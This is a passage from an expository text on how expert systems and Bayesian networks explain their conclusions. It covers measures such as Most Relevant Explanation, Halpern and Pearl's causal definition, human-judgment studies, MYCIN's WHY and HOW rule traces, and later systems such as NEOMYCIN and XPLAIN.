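The left side measures how much y helps once we have x. The right side is higher the more the evidence has counted against the alternatives to x. If x is infection B and y is infection A, the left side is 0.96 / 0.90 = 1.07 and the right side is 0.99 / 0.267 = 3.7, so MRE leaves A out of the explanation. MRE handles explaining away like this because a second cause usually adds little once the first accounts for the evidence.

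MRE also works better when someone refines the network. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* tests it on Shimony's example of a Mr Smith, who may go on a strenuous hiking holiday. He has a 20% chance of being unhealthy, in which case he has an 80% chance of staying at home. If he is unhealthy, his chance of dying is 10% at home and 90% on a hike. If he is healthy, it is 1% in either place. If he dies and the network has a single value for "hiking", the most probable explanation is that he was unhealthy and went hiking. When the network lists 100 equally likely trails separately, the most probable explanation is that he was unhealthy and stayed at home, although an unhealthy Mr Smith is much less likely to die there. MRE gives "unhealthy and hiking" in the first network, with a factor of 36, and only "unhealthy" in the second, with a factor of 26. The second answer is less specific,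 but it avoids wrongly concluding that he stayed at home.

A hypothesis can have a high factor and still be improbable. The tails-biased coin has a factor of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which makes it the MRE of the tail, but the probability that it was the coin tossed is only 8%. The factor is useful for finding what would make the tail unsurprising, but a bet on which coin was tossed should be based on the posterior probability.

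### Requiring a cause

None of these formulas requires an explanation to be a cause of the evidence. For an abnormal X-ray in a well-known test network about chest disease, *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* lists three leading explanations with their factors: lung cancer (16.4), tuberculosis (9.7) and bronchitis (1.25). Bronchitis has no effect on the X-ray in this network. Its factor is above 1 only because people with bronchitis are more likely to smoke, and smokers are more likely to have lung cancer. The factor is too small to matter much here, but such a correlation could be strong in another network. Bronchitis would then be a reason to believe that the X-ray is abnormal without explaining why it is.

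*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) defines an explanation as a fact that someone does not know for certain but that, if true, would be an actual cause of the explanandum in every situation they initially considered possible. What counts as an explanation therefore depends on what the person already knows. If a friend knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos for years, hearing about his job does not explain his lung cancer to them, but hearing what asbestos does to the lungs might. A doctor who knows the effects of asbestos but not what Mr Johansson did for a living needs to hear about the job.

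The definition relies on a separate account of *actual causes*, which uses equations to represent how each variable depends on others. In Halpern and Pearl's example, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and the forest burns down. Let M₁ and M₂ be 1 if the first and second arsonists drop their matches and 0 if they do not, and let F be 1 if the forest burns. The example has two versions:

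F = max(M₁, M₂) if either match is enough

F = min(M₁, M₂) if it takes both

A simple test for causation is whether the fire would still have happened without the first match. If the fire needs both matches, it would not have happened, so the first match was a cause. If either match is enough, the forest would have burned anyway, so the test wrongly implies that neither arsonist caused the fire. Halpern and Pearl allow the test to change some other variables as well, within limits. If we set M₂ to 0, the fire depends on M₁, so the first match was an actual cause in both versions.

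A cause of an event may not be enough to explain it. Suppose two arsonists each drop a lit match and a fire starts. If either match is enough to start the fire, naming one arsonist explains it. If it takes both, each arsonist is still a cause, but naming only one would leave the investigator looking for the other. Under reasonable assumptions about what the investigator knows, only the two together explain the fire.

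Under this definition, an infection can be present without explaining the fever. If a patient has both A and B but A alone causes the fever, then "B is present" is true but does not explain the fever.

### Comparisons with human judgments

Researchers have mostly defended these measures by appealing to their own intuitions about examples, and their intuitions conflict. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to settle the matter with a wider range of people. Pacer, Williams and colleagues, in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, compared MPE and MRE with two methods that build explanations one variable at a time, as the branches of a tree. An *explanation tree* adds whichever variable is most informative about the other unknown variables, and ranks the finished branches by posterior probability. A *causal explanation tree*, the method of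 Nielsen and Pellet, adds the variable with the most causal influence on the explanandum. It scores a branch h by how much the explanandum's probability would rise if someone intervened to make h true:

log [P(E | do(h)) / P(E)]

Here "do(h)" means setting the variables in h from outside, as in an experiment, rather than observing their values.

In the first experiment, Pacer and colleagues recruited 188 people online and analysed the answers of the 109 who finished, followed the instructions and passed checks that they had read the material. Each participant read a story about either alien diseases or lake ecology. The story matched one of two Bayesian networks. Participants then wrote down the single best explanation of an event.

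In the disease version of the simpler network, half the aliens carry a gene that makes a disease more likely. Among carriers, 75% are vaccinated, compared with 25% of non-carriers. A carrier's chance of getting the disease is 60% with the vaccine and 70% without. Among aliens with the disease, 50% are vaccinated carriers and only 19% are unvaccinated carriers, so the MPE is that the alien had the gene and the vaccine. But 73% of participants with this network chose the equivalent of having the gene and not the vaccine. They seem to have wanted factors that promote the disease, and the vaccine slightly protects against it.

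The other network represented a circuit in which current can flow if gate A fails, if B and C both fail, or if B and D both fail. Participants split between "B and C" (43%) and "A" (40%).

In the second experiment, 165 of the 245 people recruited rated explanations that the researchers supplied. The table below gives the results of both experiments. The first two columns give the correlation between each model's ranking and how often participants produced each explanation. The last two measure how much the model's top-ranked explanations overlapped with those that participants rated highest.

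| Model | Producing: gene | Producing: circuit | Rating: gene (maximum 3.5) | Rating: circuit (maximum 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable explanation | 0.32 | −0.06 | 2.64 | 5.26 |
| Most Relevant Explanation | 0.83 | 0.20 | 2.96 | 5.43 |
| Explanation tree | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.55 | 4.99 |
| Causal explanation tree | 0.93 | 0.22 | 3.00 | 5.60 |

The numbers for the two tree models come from applying the scoring rule to all the candidates. When the causal tree was also used to generate the candidates, its correlation for the circuit fell from 0.22 to 0.06. A tree that branches first on A cannot produce both "A" and "B and C" as separate explanations, and those were the two most popular answers.

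MRE and the causal scoring rule fitted better than the two models based on posterior probability in every comparison. The evidence is fairly strong for the gene network and weak for the circuit, where even the best correlations narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither example was neutral, because earlier researchers had used the gene network to argue for causal explanation trees and the circuit to argue for MRE. Pacer and colleagues used one from each side to be fair. None of the models explains the popularity of "B and C", which is less probable and more complicated than "A" in this version of the circuit.

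The experiments also measured which explanations people like, rather than which are true. If a program told every owner of a sick alien that the alien had missed its vaccination, most owners would like the explanation, but it would usually be wrong.

### The reasons behind the winning hypothesis

Whichever measure a program uses, it returns a hypothesis. Lacave and Díez observed that methods of this kind do not show why that hypothesis ranked above the alternatives. Pearl recommended reporting the probability of the best explanation together with that of the second best, which at least shows how close the two are.

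A physician may also need to know how the program compared its answer with the alternatives. In the case with four diseases, the program answers "D2 and D3". Suppose the physician had expected D1, which can cause both symptoms alone. The program ranked D1 lower mainly because it affects only 1% of patients and seldom causes the first symptom. If D1 affected more than about 8% of patients, it would have ranked first. The program's answer may well be wrong in a clinic where D1 is common, but the physician cannot learn this from the names of the two diseases or their probability.

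## Explaining the steps with rule traces

MYCIN's ability to explain its reasoning grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the project's book, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE, which displayed the rule behind MYCIN's current request for information. At first it printed the rule in LISP, the language MYCIN was written in. The researchers then realised that the same rule in English would partly justify the request to a physician. Randall Davis renamed the command WHY, added a second command called HOW, and made MYCIN record its whole line of reasoning. This work became TEIRESIAS, a program for explaining and debugging MYCIN.

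### From a rule to a tree of goals

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives a typical MYCIN rule with two premises and a conclusion: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and is a coccus (a round bacterium), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria.

The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 (definitely false) and 1 (definitely true). It represents how strongly the program should believe the conclusion if the premises are definitely true. If the premises have a certainty of 0.5, the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Certainty factors look like probabilities but do not obey the laws of probability.

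MYCIN stored the conclusion of this rule as

`(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`

where CNTXT stands for the organism under consideration, TALLY for the certainty of the premises, and 800 for 0.8. The developers built all the rules from a library of 60 such components and gave each component a template for its English translation. They therefore did not need to write a separate description of each rule. The program could translate any new rule built from the same components.

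Backward chaining through such rules created a tree of goals. To identify an organism, for example, MYCIN might first have to determine its category, and that might require information only the physician could provide, such as whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

MYCIN recorded all this in a *history tree*. Each node represented a goal and listed any question put to the physician, the rules tried, and whether each rule succeeded or why it failed. A node could list many rules because most of them gave uncertain conclusions. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains that MYCIN therefore had to consider every rule about a hypothesis instead of stopping at the first success.

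### WHY and HOW

WHY moves up the tree from a question to the goal behind it, and HOW moves down from a conclusion to the rules and answers that produced it.

In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program restates the physician's question to show its interpretation, then prints the goal: "This will aid in determining the category of ORGANISM-1." It then lists the facts already established about the organism, which is gram-negative, is rod-shaped, and can grow with or without oxygen. Under Rule 037, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

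A second WHY moves up another level and shows that the category matters because Rule 003 uses it to identify the organism. By repeating the command, the physician can eventually reach the goal at the top of the tree, choosing a treatment.

MYCIN numbers the lines of each answer, so the physician can type HOW 1.3 to find out how it established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen. The program replies that Rule 027 gave this conclusion a certainty of 0.8 and gave a certainty of 0.2 to the organism being anaerobic. When the physician types HOW 1.1, about the staining test, the program replies, "You said so [question 11]."

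The fever case would work the same way. Suppose a program has three invented rules:

1. If the patient has a fever, there is evidence for infection A (0.8) and infection B (0.1).
2. If the patient has a fever and the test for B is positive, there is evidence for infection B (0.7).
3. If the patient has infection B, the treatment should cover B (1.0).

The program's goal is to decide what the treatment should cover. Rule 3 requires it to determine which infections the patient has, so it tries Rule 1 and prompts the physician about fever. It then tries Rule 2 and prompts for the test result. If the physician now types WHY, the program replies that the result will help determine which infection the patient has. It has already established that the patient has a fever, so if the test is positive, Rule 2 will give evidence for B.

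Suppose the test is positive and the physician types HOW about infection B. The answer is that Rule 1 gave a certainty of 0.1 and Rule 2 gave 0.7. MYCIN's method of combining two positive certainty factors gives

0.1 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.73

The physician could keep asking HOW down to the two findings, where MYCIN would answer "You said so." The answer to HOW gives the fever as a reason to believe in B, as a process explanation should. MYCIN's developers did not include a way to ask what caused a finding, so a physician who wanted an evidence explanation had to work it out from the diagnosis.

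The result for B happens to be close to the Bayesian network's 0.733, but the result for A is very different. In the network, the positive test lowered the probability of A to 0.345, because B now accounted for the fever. No rule lowers A, so it stays at 0.8 and still ranks above B. If the physician asks HOW about A, the program will cite Rule 1 and the fever. This is an accurate explanation of poor reasoning, and it lets the physician see that the test result had no effect on A.

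A rule writer can prevent this mistake by including the exception in the rule. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes a MYCIN rule that treats a certain rash as evidence for Neisseria only if the patient does not have leukaemia, because leukaemia could be causing the rash.

### Questions in English

WHY and HOW belonged to a module called the *reasoning status checker*, which worked only during a consultation. A second module, the *general question answerer*, accepted questions in English during or after the consultation. It looked up words in a dictionary of about 1,400 entries and matched the question against about 50 patterns to determine its type. Each type had its own code for finding the answer, which Scott and colleagues call a specialist.

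Users could ask some questions about the knowledge base without referring to a particular patient. For instance, when a user asked how MYCIN decides that an organism is a contaminant, it listed ten rules and offered to display them. Lacave and Díez would call this explanation of the model.

Other questions were about a particular consultation, including conclusions MYCIN had not reached. In one example, the physician asks why it ruled out streptococcus. The specialist first finds every rule that could have concluded streptococcus, which is only Rule 033, and then checks the history tree to see what happened to it. MYCIN never tried the rule because it requires a coccus, and MYCIN had already established that the organism was not one. When the physician asks why it could not be a coccus, the answer is that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

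Sometimes MYCIN did not look for a fact because its reasoning did not require it. In another example, the physician asks whether MYCIN found out about the patient's blood count. Only Rule 109 would have used the blood count, and only to determine whether the organism was a contaminant. MYCIN had not needed to determine this, because the rules that depended on it had failed for other reasons or did not apply. MYCIN also skipped rules that would have made its reasoning circular. For example, it did not use Rule 112, which infers the organism's category from its identity, because it needed the category to find the identity.

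The history tree distinguishes rules that failed from rules that MYCIN had no reason to try, so it shows which alternatives MYCIN considered.

Rule traces were useful for finding errors. *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS, describes an expert who disagrees with MYCIN's diagnosis of Pseudomonas. One premise of the rule behind the diagnosis is that the organism's category is unknown. The expert uses HOW to ask why it is unknown, and learns that two rules about the category failed and none succeeded. The other findings should have been enough for MYCIN to work out the category, so the expert concludes that a rule is missing. The developers had removed a rule to create this error, so the example shows that a trace can reveal a gap in the knowledge base, but not how often this would happen in practice.

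### Leaving out steps

A full trace can be tedious. Few physicians need to read that a gram-positive organism shaped like a rod belongs to the category of gram-positive rods. Davis therefore gave TEIRESIAS a rough measure of how much each rule would tell the user:

information in a rule = −log (certainty factor)

A definitional rule has a certainty factor of 1, so its information is zero. A rule with a certainty factor of 0.9 has a little information, and one with 0.2 has about 15 times as much. The program adds up these values along the line of reasoning and scales the total so that the distance to the top of the tree is 10. If the user types WHY 4, the program gives a single answer that covers about four-tenths of that distance and omits the steps in between. Near-certain rules add almost nothing to the distance, so the program can merge many of them into one answer. If the answer is too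 compressed, the user can type EXPLAIN to see the missing steps.

In one example, MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the organism was present in significant numbers. An ordinary WHY goes through three rules to connect this question to the organisms that the treatment should cover, while WHY 4 connects them directly.

*Explanation* admits that this measure has no formal justification, because certainty factors are not probabilities, and that it ignores what the user already knows. The measure also treats rules that conclude with certainty as if they were obvious. Rule 162 concludes with certainty that treatment should cover bacteroides if the organism came from a blood culture, entered through the gut, and infected a patient with weakened defences. A medical student could learn a lot from that rule, but its measured information is zero. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*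 (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) reported that people seldom used the numbered WHY because they had to choose the level of detail themselves.

### Why a rule trace is faithful

A rule trace is faithful because the program generates the explanation from the same rules it executes. When a physician types WHY, TEIRESIAS reads the rule MYCIN is about to apply, checks which premises MYCIN has already established, and translates the rule into English. If an expert changes the certainty factor in Rule 037 from 0.8 to 0.6, both the diagnosis and the explanation will use the new number. The history tree also follows the reasoning closely, because MYCIN writes it as it tries the rules.

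The developers also put accuracy ahead of comprehensibility. According to *Explanation*, they were sometimes tempted to "dress things up just a bit" and hide the less impressive parts of MYCIN's behaviour. They resisted because they needed the explanations for debugging, which required seeing what the program really did.

This guarantee applies to the content of the rules and the record of their use. It is weaker for the way MYCIN selects rules, because the developers built that knowledge into the explanation code by hand. Almost any change to MYCIN's control structure required a matching change to TEIRESIAS, and without it the explanations could become wrong. If a HOW question is about a goal that MYCIN has not yet reached, there is no record to read, so TEIRESIAS predicts the answer using separate code that simulates what MYCIN will do next.

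The guarantee also holds only at one level of detail. TEIRESIAS treats the use of a rule as the smallest step and does not explain the LISP operations that carry it out. Any such system has to choose a smallest step. *Explanation* gives the example of a chess program. Reporting only that it picked the best move would be too vague, while listing the processor's operations would be useless to a chess player. Rules worked well as the smallest step for MYCIN because experts had written them in medical terms. According to the chapter, a program using Bayes' theorem probably could not explain its calculations at any level of detail to a physician unfamiliar with the method.

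A rule trace may be accurate but incomplete. Wallis and Shortliffe thought MYCIN's answers accurately described part of its reasoning, but pointed out that a user who wanted to understand the overall approach had to ask for all of the rules.

### Rules that look like medicine

When Clancey tried to use MYCIN's knowledge base to teach medical students, he found that its rules lacked justifications. He also found that some rules mainly controlled the program, but MYCIN's explanations displayed them in the same form as medical rules.

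Some of MYCIN's rules spare the physician pointless questions. For example, if a patient has never had surgery, MYCIN can conclude that they have not had heart surgery. The purpose of other rules is harder to see. In one consultation, MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences, and the physician types WHY several times. The answers include a rule that if the patient is not immunosuppressed, "it is definite (1.0)" that they have not received corticosteroids. As a medical inference, this is strangely confident. The rule probably exists so that MYCIN can skip the question about steroids when the patient's defences are normal, but in the trace it appears as an inference about the patient.

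Certainty factors can mislead in the same way. Clancey reports that the certainty factors in MYCIN's causal rules also reflected how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment, whereas a physician would naturally read "suggestive evidence (.6)" as a statement of likelihood alone. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* describes rules that give Pseudomonas more weight once there is some evidence for it, because failing to treat it is so risky. Even a faithful translation of such a rule does not show how much of the number comes from the evidence and how much from the danger.

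The rule at the top of the tree is a procedure written as an ordinary if-then statement. MYCIN must first carry out the rule's three premises in order: gather information about the patient's cultures and current treatment, determine which of the organisms found need treatment, and consider what other organisms might be present. It then carries out the conclusion, which is to determine the best treatment.

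### What the order of clauses hides

The order of premises also matters in ordinary rules. MYCIN's rule about alcoholism and meningitis requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age premise comes first so that MYCIN will not ask the physician about a child's drinking. If the physician types WHY when asked about alcohol, the answer lists the patient's age as already established, alongside the medical premises. It does not include the reason for the age premise, so a reader could easily suppose that being over 17 is part of the evidence for the infection.

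MYCIN also cannot explain why it determines that a patient has meningitis before it determines whether the infection is bacterial. The rule's author may have had a good reason for putting the premises in that order, but did not record it in the system. *Explanation* acknowledges that experts had ordered the premises of some rules so that MYCIN would investigate certain things first, and that nothing in the system identified those rules.

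The order of the rules was often arbitrary. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It considered alcoholism before steroids because the rule about alcoholism was number 535 and the one about steroids was number 543. WHY always explained what the information was for, so it could not tell the user why MYCIN asked a question at that point. A student could wrongly assume that the order of the questions reflected a diagnostic strategy.

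MYCIN also asked some questions for reasons outside the tree. Physicians had complained about the order of its questions, so the developers made the program collect certain standard facts about each culture or organism as soon as it came up. They then had to write a special answer for TEIRESIAS to give when someone typed WHY at one of these questions, stating that the fact is a standard one to collect and listing what it may be useful for later.

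### Choosing the drugs

Once MYCIN had diagnosed an infection, it had to choose a treatment. Prescribing the best drug for each organism could mean giving one patient four drugs, but physicians usually wanted to give no more than two. MYCIN's first program for choosing drugs was written directly in LISP rather than as rules, so the rule trace could show a physician how MYCIN had identified an organism but not why it had recommended a particular drug.

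The developers started again instead of adding explanations to the old code, because its logic was too confusing to explain easily. Clancey recalls in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* that they had patched it for so many special cases that they were losing track of what any change would do.

The new version first uses rules to rank the suitable drugs for each organism as first, second or third choices. It then proposes combinations in a fixed order of preference, which begins:

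1. one first-choice drug
2. two first-choice drugs
3. one first-choice and one second-choice drug
4. one first-choice and one third-choice drug

It checks that each proposal covers all the most likely organisms, that no two drugs belong to the same class, and that the patient has no allergy or other condition that rules out a drug. It recommends the first proposal that passes.

As MYCIN runs, it records each reason for or against a drug, and another program, CHRONICLER, retrieves these records to answer questions. In one case, MYCIN recommends chloramphenicol for E. coli because it is a standard treatment for that organism in meningitis, the organism is sensitive to it, nothing about the patient rules it out, and it belongs to the smallest combination of drugs that covers all the organisms. In another, MYCIN rejects penicillin because it is not certain that the organism is sensitive to it,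 and better drugs are available.

CHRONICLER can also compare the drugs a physician proposes with MYCIN's. One physician suggests ampicillin and gentamicin, which are a first and a third choice for the organisms they have to treat. CHRONICLER gives the reason for preferring MYCIN's combination: it has a first and a second choice, so it comes earlier in the list.

These explanations are less directly tied to the program than a rule trace. Clancey rearranged the reasons to make them easier to follow, so they don't always appear in the order the program used them. For example, the explanation for chloramphenicol mentions the small number of drugs last, although the program proposes a combination before it checks for allergies. CHRONICLER can give further details from a rule if a decision depends on one of MYCIN's rules, but if the decision depends on LISP code, the explanation relies on a record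 that a programmer set the code up to leave. If someone later changed a test in the code but not the record, CHRONICLER would give a reason that the program no longer used.

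## What a trace leaves out

One of MYCIN's rules reads: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalled that this rule puzzled him when he joined the project in 1975. He understood the words but not why the rule was correct. It is correct because tetracycline, an antibiotic, settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could cite the rule and the child's age, but its knowledge base contained nothing about teeth.

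This became a practical problem in GUIDON, the program Clancey built to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. A student who learns the tetracycline rule without the reason for it will not know when to break it. Clancey pointed out that tetracycline will not kill a young child but an infection might, so a physician may have to prescribe the drug and accept the discoloured teeth.

Knowing the reasons also helps with cases that no rule covers. The fungus Coccidioides lives in the San Joaquin Valley, but it once caused meningitis in people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had not been to the valley, because unusual winds had carried it to them. Physicians who knew how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN's rules could not have covered them.

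The missing reasons also made the program harder to maintain. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reported that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify.

### Structure, strategy and support

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into structure, strategy and support, and illustrated them with a rule about steroids. If a patient has bacterial meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, the rule gives some evidence for E. coli and two other bacteria.

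*Support* is the knowledge that justifies a rule, for example that steroids weaken the immune system and so leave the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body.

*Strategy* is the plan for which goals and hypotheses to pursue first. For example, a physician might think of steroids while looking for anything that would widen the range of likely causes.

*Structure* is the classification that connects a general plan to particular rules. Steroids are one of several things that weaken a patient's defences, and the three bacteria belong to a group that is an unusual cause of meningitis. A physician who decides to consider unusual causes can therefore arrive at this rule. MYCIN contained very little of this knowledge explicitly. Its knowledge base did not even include the fact that E. coli is a bacterium.

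Some rules need hardly any support. If a rule says that a male patient is not pregnant, it is enough to point out that this is common knowledge. Other rules follow from a definition, or from the properties that identify a kind of organism. Rules about causes need more, and it is not obvious where their explanations should stop. Clancey expanded the tetracycline rule like this:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds in growing bones → discoloured teeth → an undesirable change in the body → do not prescribe it

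We could also explain the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, and the physics behind that chemistry. But most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug blackens teeth, because they already know why that is bad. Clancey concluded that a satisfying explanation has to connect the rule to something the listener already understands.

Explaining a rule can mean moving to a more general idea instead of a more detailed mechanism. For example, one rule treats a low white blood cell count as evidence for the same three bacteria as the steroids rule. A teacher could explain that a low count is a form of weakened immunity, which leaves people vulnerable to bacteria they already carry. The same explanation helps the student understand the steroids rule.

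A demonstration program applied this idea to MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis was that alcoholism allows organisms from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences.

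### Reasons that were never steps

Experts can follow a rule without reasoning through its support, so a complete process explanation need not include that support. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously followed. Tetracycline, for example, affects growing teeth in the same way in every child, so a physician does not need to work through the mechanism for each new patient.

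If so, the fact about teeth justifies the physician's decision without being a step in it. The fact was not a step in MYCIN's decision either, because MYCIN had no record of it.

Physicians do use causal knowledge when a finding is very unusual. If they find a bacterium in the heart that normally lives in the mouth, they may ask whether the patient has had dental work recently. They also use it to check a diagnosis. A physician who has diagnosed pneumonia may add that the bacteria in the patient's blood must have come from the lungs. This completes the account of the illness, but it is inferred from the diagnosis and is not evidence for it. Clancey therefore did not think that rewriting MYCIN's rules to reason through every causal step would necessarily improve them.

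A justification can also be useful even if it is false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited this explanation, but the rule is still reliable and the explanation is still a good way to remember it.

Clancey later became less confident that support could be objective. In his 1993 notes he still endorsed the framework of structure, strategy and support, but wrote that people can produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change. He suggested instead recording a design rationale, an account of what had been wrong with the previous version of the model, given how people had used it.

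### Making strategy explicit

Unlike support, strategy directs the reasoning as it happens, so a process explanation that omits it is incomplete. MYCIN could already use *metarules*, which are rules about the use of other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one metarule put rules mentioning one family of bacteria before rules mentioning another. This ordering followed the principle of considering common causes first. But like the tetracycline rule, the metarule omitted the reasons behind it, which were this principle and the fact that the first family was the more common cause.

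Clancey rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge base as a new program, NEOMYCIN, which kept the medical facts separate from the method of diagnosis. The method consists of tasks, such as pursuing a hypothesis, and metarules for carrying them out. These metarules do not mention particular diseases. One metarule is that if a hypothesis has unusual causes, the program should pursue them.

Suppose the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis. NEOMYCIN looks up its unusual causes, adds them to its list of hypotheses, and pursues each in turn. One of these causes is the group of bacteria in the steroids rule. A low white blood cell count would be evidence for this group, but the program first prompts the user to say whether the patient has weakened defences in general. Clancey designed it this way because physicians save time by starting with broad questions.

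This allowed NEOMYCIN to give a different kind of answer to WHY. In an example that Southwick reproduces, a user asks why it matters whether a patient, Mary, was recently in hospital. NEOMYCIN replies that it is looking into her past medical history to round out the diagnostic information. MYCIN would have replied with a rule and the goal it served.

NEOMYCIN's strategic explanations are faithful for the same reason as MYCIN's rule traces: the program executes the metarules it cites. But some of its strategy was still implicit. The order of the metarules made NEOMYCIN consider alternatives at the same level of its disease hierarchy before it looked at their subtypes, and nothing in the program stated this preference. Clancey had needed many hours of discussion with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules to recover even the explicit part, because the rules did not record what each premise was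 for.

### Recording the reasons while writing the program

In *XPLAIN*, William Swartout (1983) looked for a way to capture support. He began with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an existing program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a group of heart drugs. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the toxic dose is not much larger than the useful one, so the program recommended less for patients who were likely to be sensitive to the drug.

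The Advisor could already translate its own code into English. If a user asked how it checked for sensitivity due to calcium, it replied that when the calcium level in the blood was above 10, it set the "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added high calcium to the "reasons of reduction". This was accurate, but much of it described record keeping. It did not explain why calcium mattered, and barely showed that the program would lower the dose.

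In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows try the program and ask him questions. Some asked how it calculated something, which a translation of the code could explain. Others wanted a justification. One person asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. Someone else was unsure whether abnormal but unchanging kidney function counted as "stable".

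The programmers had used medical knowledge like the fact about surgery when they wrote the Advisor, but the program could run without it. Swartout compared this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the program itself and recorded its reasons. XPLAIN did not deal with misunderstandings like the one about "stable".

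XPLAIN's program writer used two bodies of knowledge. One, the *domain model*, contained facts about causes. For instance, high calcium and low potassium both increase the heart's *automaticity*, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis also increases automaticity, and too much automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

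The *domain principles* were general methods for doing things. The principle for anticipating a drug's toxicity had three parts:

- **Goal:** anticipate toxicity.
- **Domain rationale:** look for a finding that can cause a dangerous change which a higher level of the drug can also cause.
- **Prototype method:** if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose; otherwise, maintain it.

The writer built the digitalis program by breaking the goal of administering digitalis into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity. It then searched the domain model for findings that fitted the rationale. A finding had to be something other than a raised level of digitalis, and its effect had to be at least additive with the drug's. High calcium and low potassium both qualified, so the writer created a step for each, such as reducing the dose if the patient's potassium was low. It continued to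 break down the goals until it reached basic operations such as multiplication.

The writer saved all of this in a tree called the *refinement structure*, which XPLAIN used to answer questions. When the finished program prompts for the patient's potassium level and the user types "why?", it displays an explanation that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity. Low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation, so the program reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the user then types "why?" about calcium, the program gives a shorter answer that notes the similarity to potassium. The old Advisor would have displayed only that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium, as a step in checking sensitivities, which was a step in beginning therapy.

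When the finished program advises on a patient, it checks the potassium level and adjusts the dose without reasoning about automaticity. The writer used the facts about automaticity earlier, to derive that check. XPLAIN's justifications are still faithful to that derivation, because they report facts that the writer used. If a developer deleted the fact about calcium and ran the writer again, the new program would contain neither the step about calcium nor a justification for it. Prewritten explanations lack this link, which is why Swartout thought they were hard to keep consistent with a program.

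The record does not justify everything. XPLAIN obtained any numerical weights it needed from the developer, so the domain model could show why the dose should be lower but not by how much. The writer also took the domain model and the principles as given, so the program would report a false fact in the model the same way as a true one.

### Causes in an account of reasoning

By the end of the 1980s, researchers had begun to divide explanation into separate tasks. In *Explaining control strategies in problem solving*, Chandrasekaran, Tanner and Josephson (1989) distinguished three: explaining a decision in terms of the case data, justifying the knowledge behind it, and explaining the control strategy. Southwick similarly divided explanations into reasoning trace, deep and strategic explanations.

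In Southwick's example of the car with the clogged fuel filter, the reasoning trace cites the spluttering and the program's rule. The deep explanation gives the justification, which is that a clogged filter cuts off the petrol. The strategic explanation adds that, of three engine systems, the program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed to it.

The reasoning trace and the strategic explanation are about the program, but the deep explanation is about cars. It can be understood as a general claim or as a claim about this car:

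- A clogged filter starves an engine of petrol.
- The clogged filter starved this engine of petrol.

The general claim justifies the program's rule. If clogged filters make engines splutter, then spluttering is a reason to suspect the filter. The claim about this car is an evidence explanation, because it is about what caused the breakdown. If a mechanic finds that the filter is clean and the tank is empty, then the evidence explanation was false, but the general claim is still true.

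A deep explanation can therefore look like an account of the program's reasoning but contain an evidence explanation. A driver who asks why the program diagnosed a clogged filter learns how a clogged filter stops an engine. That helps the driver judge whether the diagnosis makes sense, but it doesn't reveal that the program inferred the clog directly from the spluttering, or whether it considered an empty tank.

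The causes in a justification do not always explain the evidence in the case at hand. When a physician decides against tetracycline because it can discolour a child's teeth, there is no discolouration to explain. The causal claim is about what would happen if the child took the drug.

*A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) points out that explanation of evidence is not usually counted as an explanation feature in systems like MYCIN, because producing hypotheses is their main task. This may be one reason the overlap between diagnosing and explaining the evidence is easy to miss. When a deep explanation repeats the diagnosis and adds a mechanism, it can seem to show more of the reasoning, although it only adds detail about the hypothesis.

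### Reconstructing an explanation

Michael Wick and William Thompson went further and separated the explanation from the steps of the reasoning. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), they argued that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, and so suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than the people who used it. In their alternative, *reconstructive explanation*, a second program works out how to explain the conclusion. They had already described explanation as "complex problem solving" in the subtitle of their 1989 paper, *Reconstructive Explanation*.

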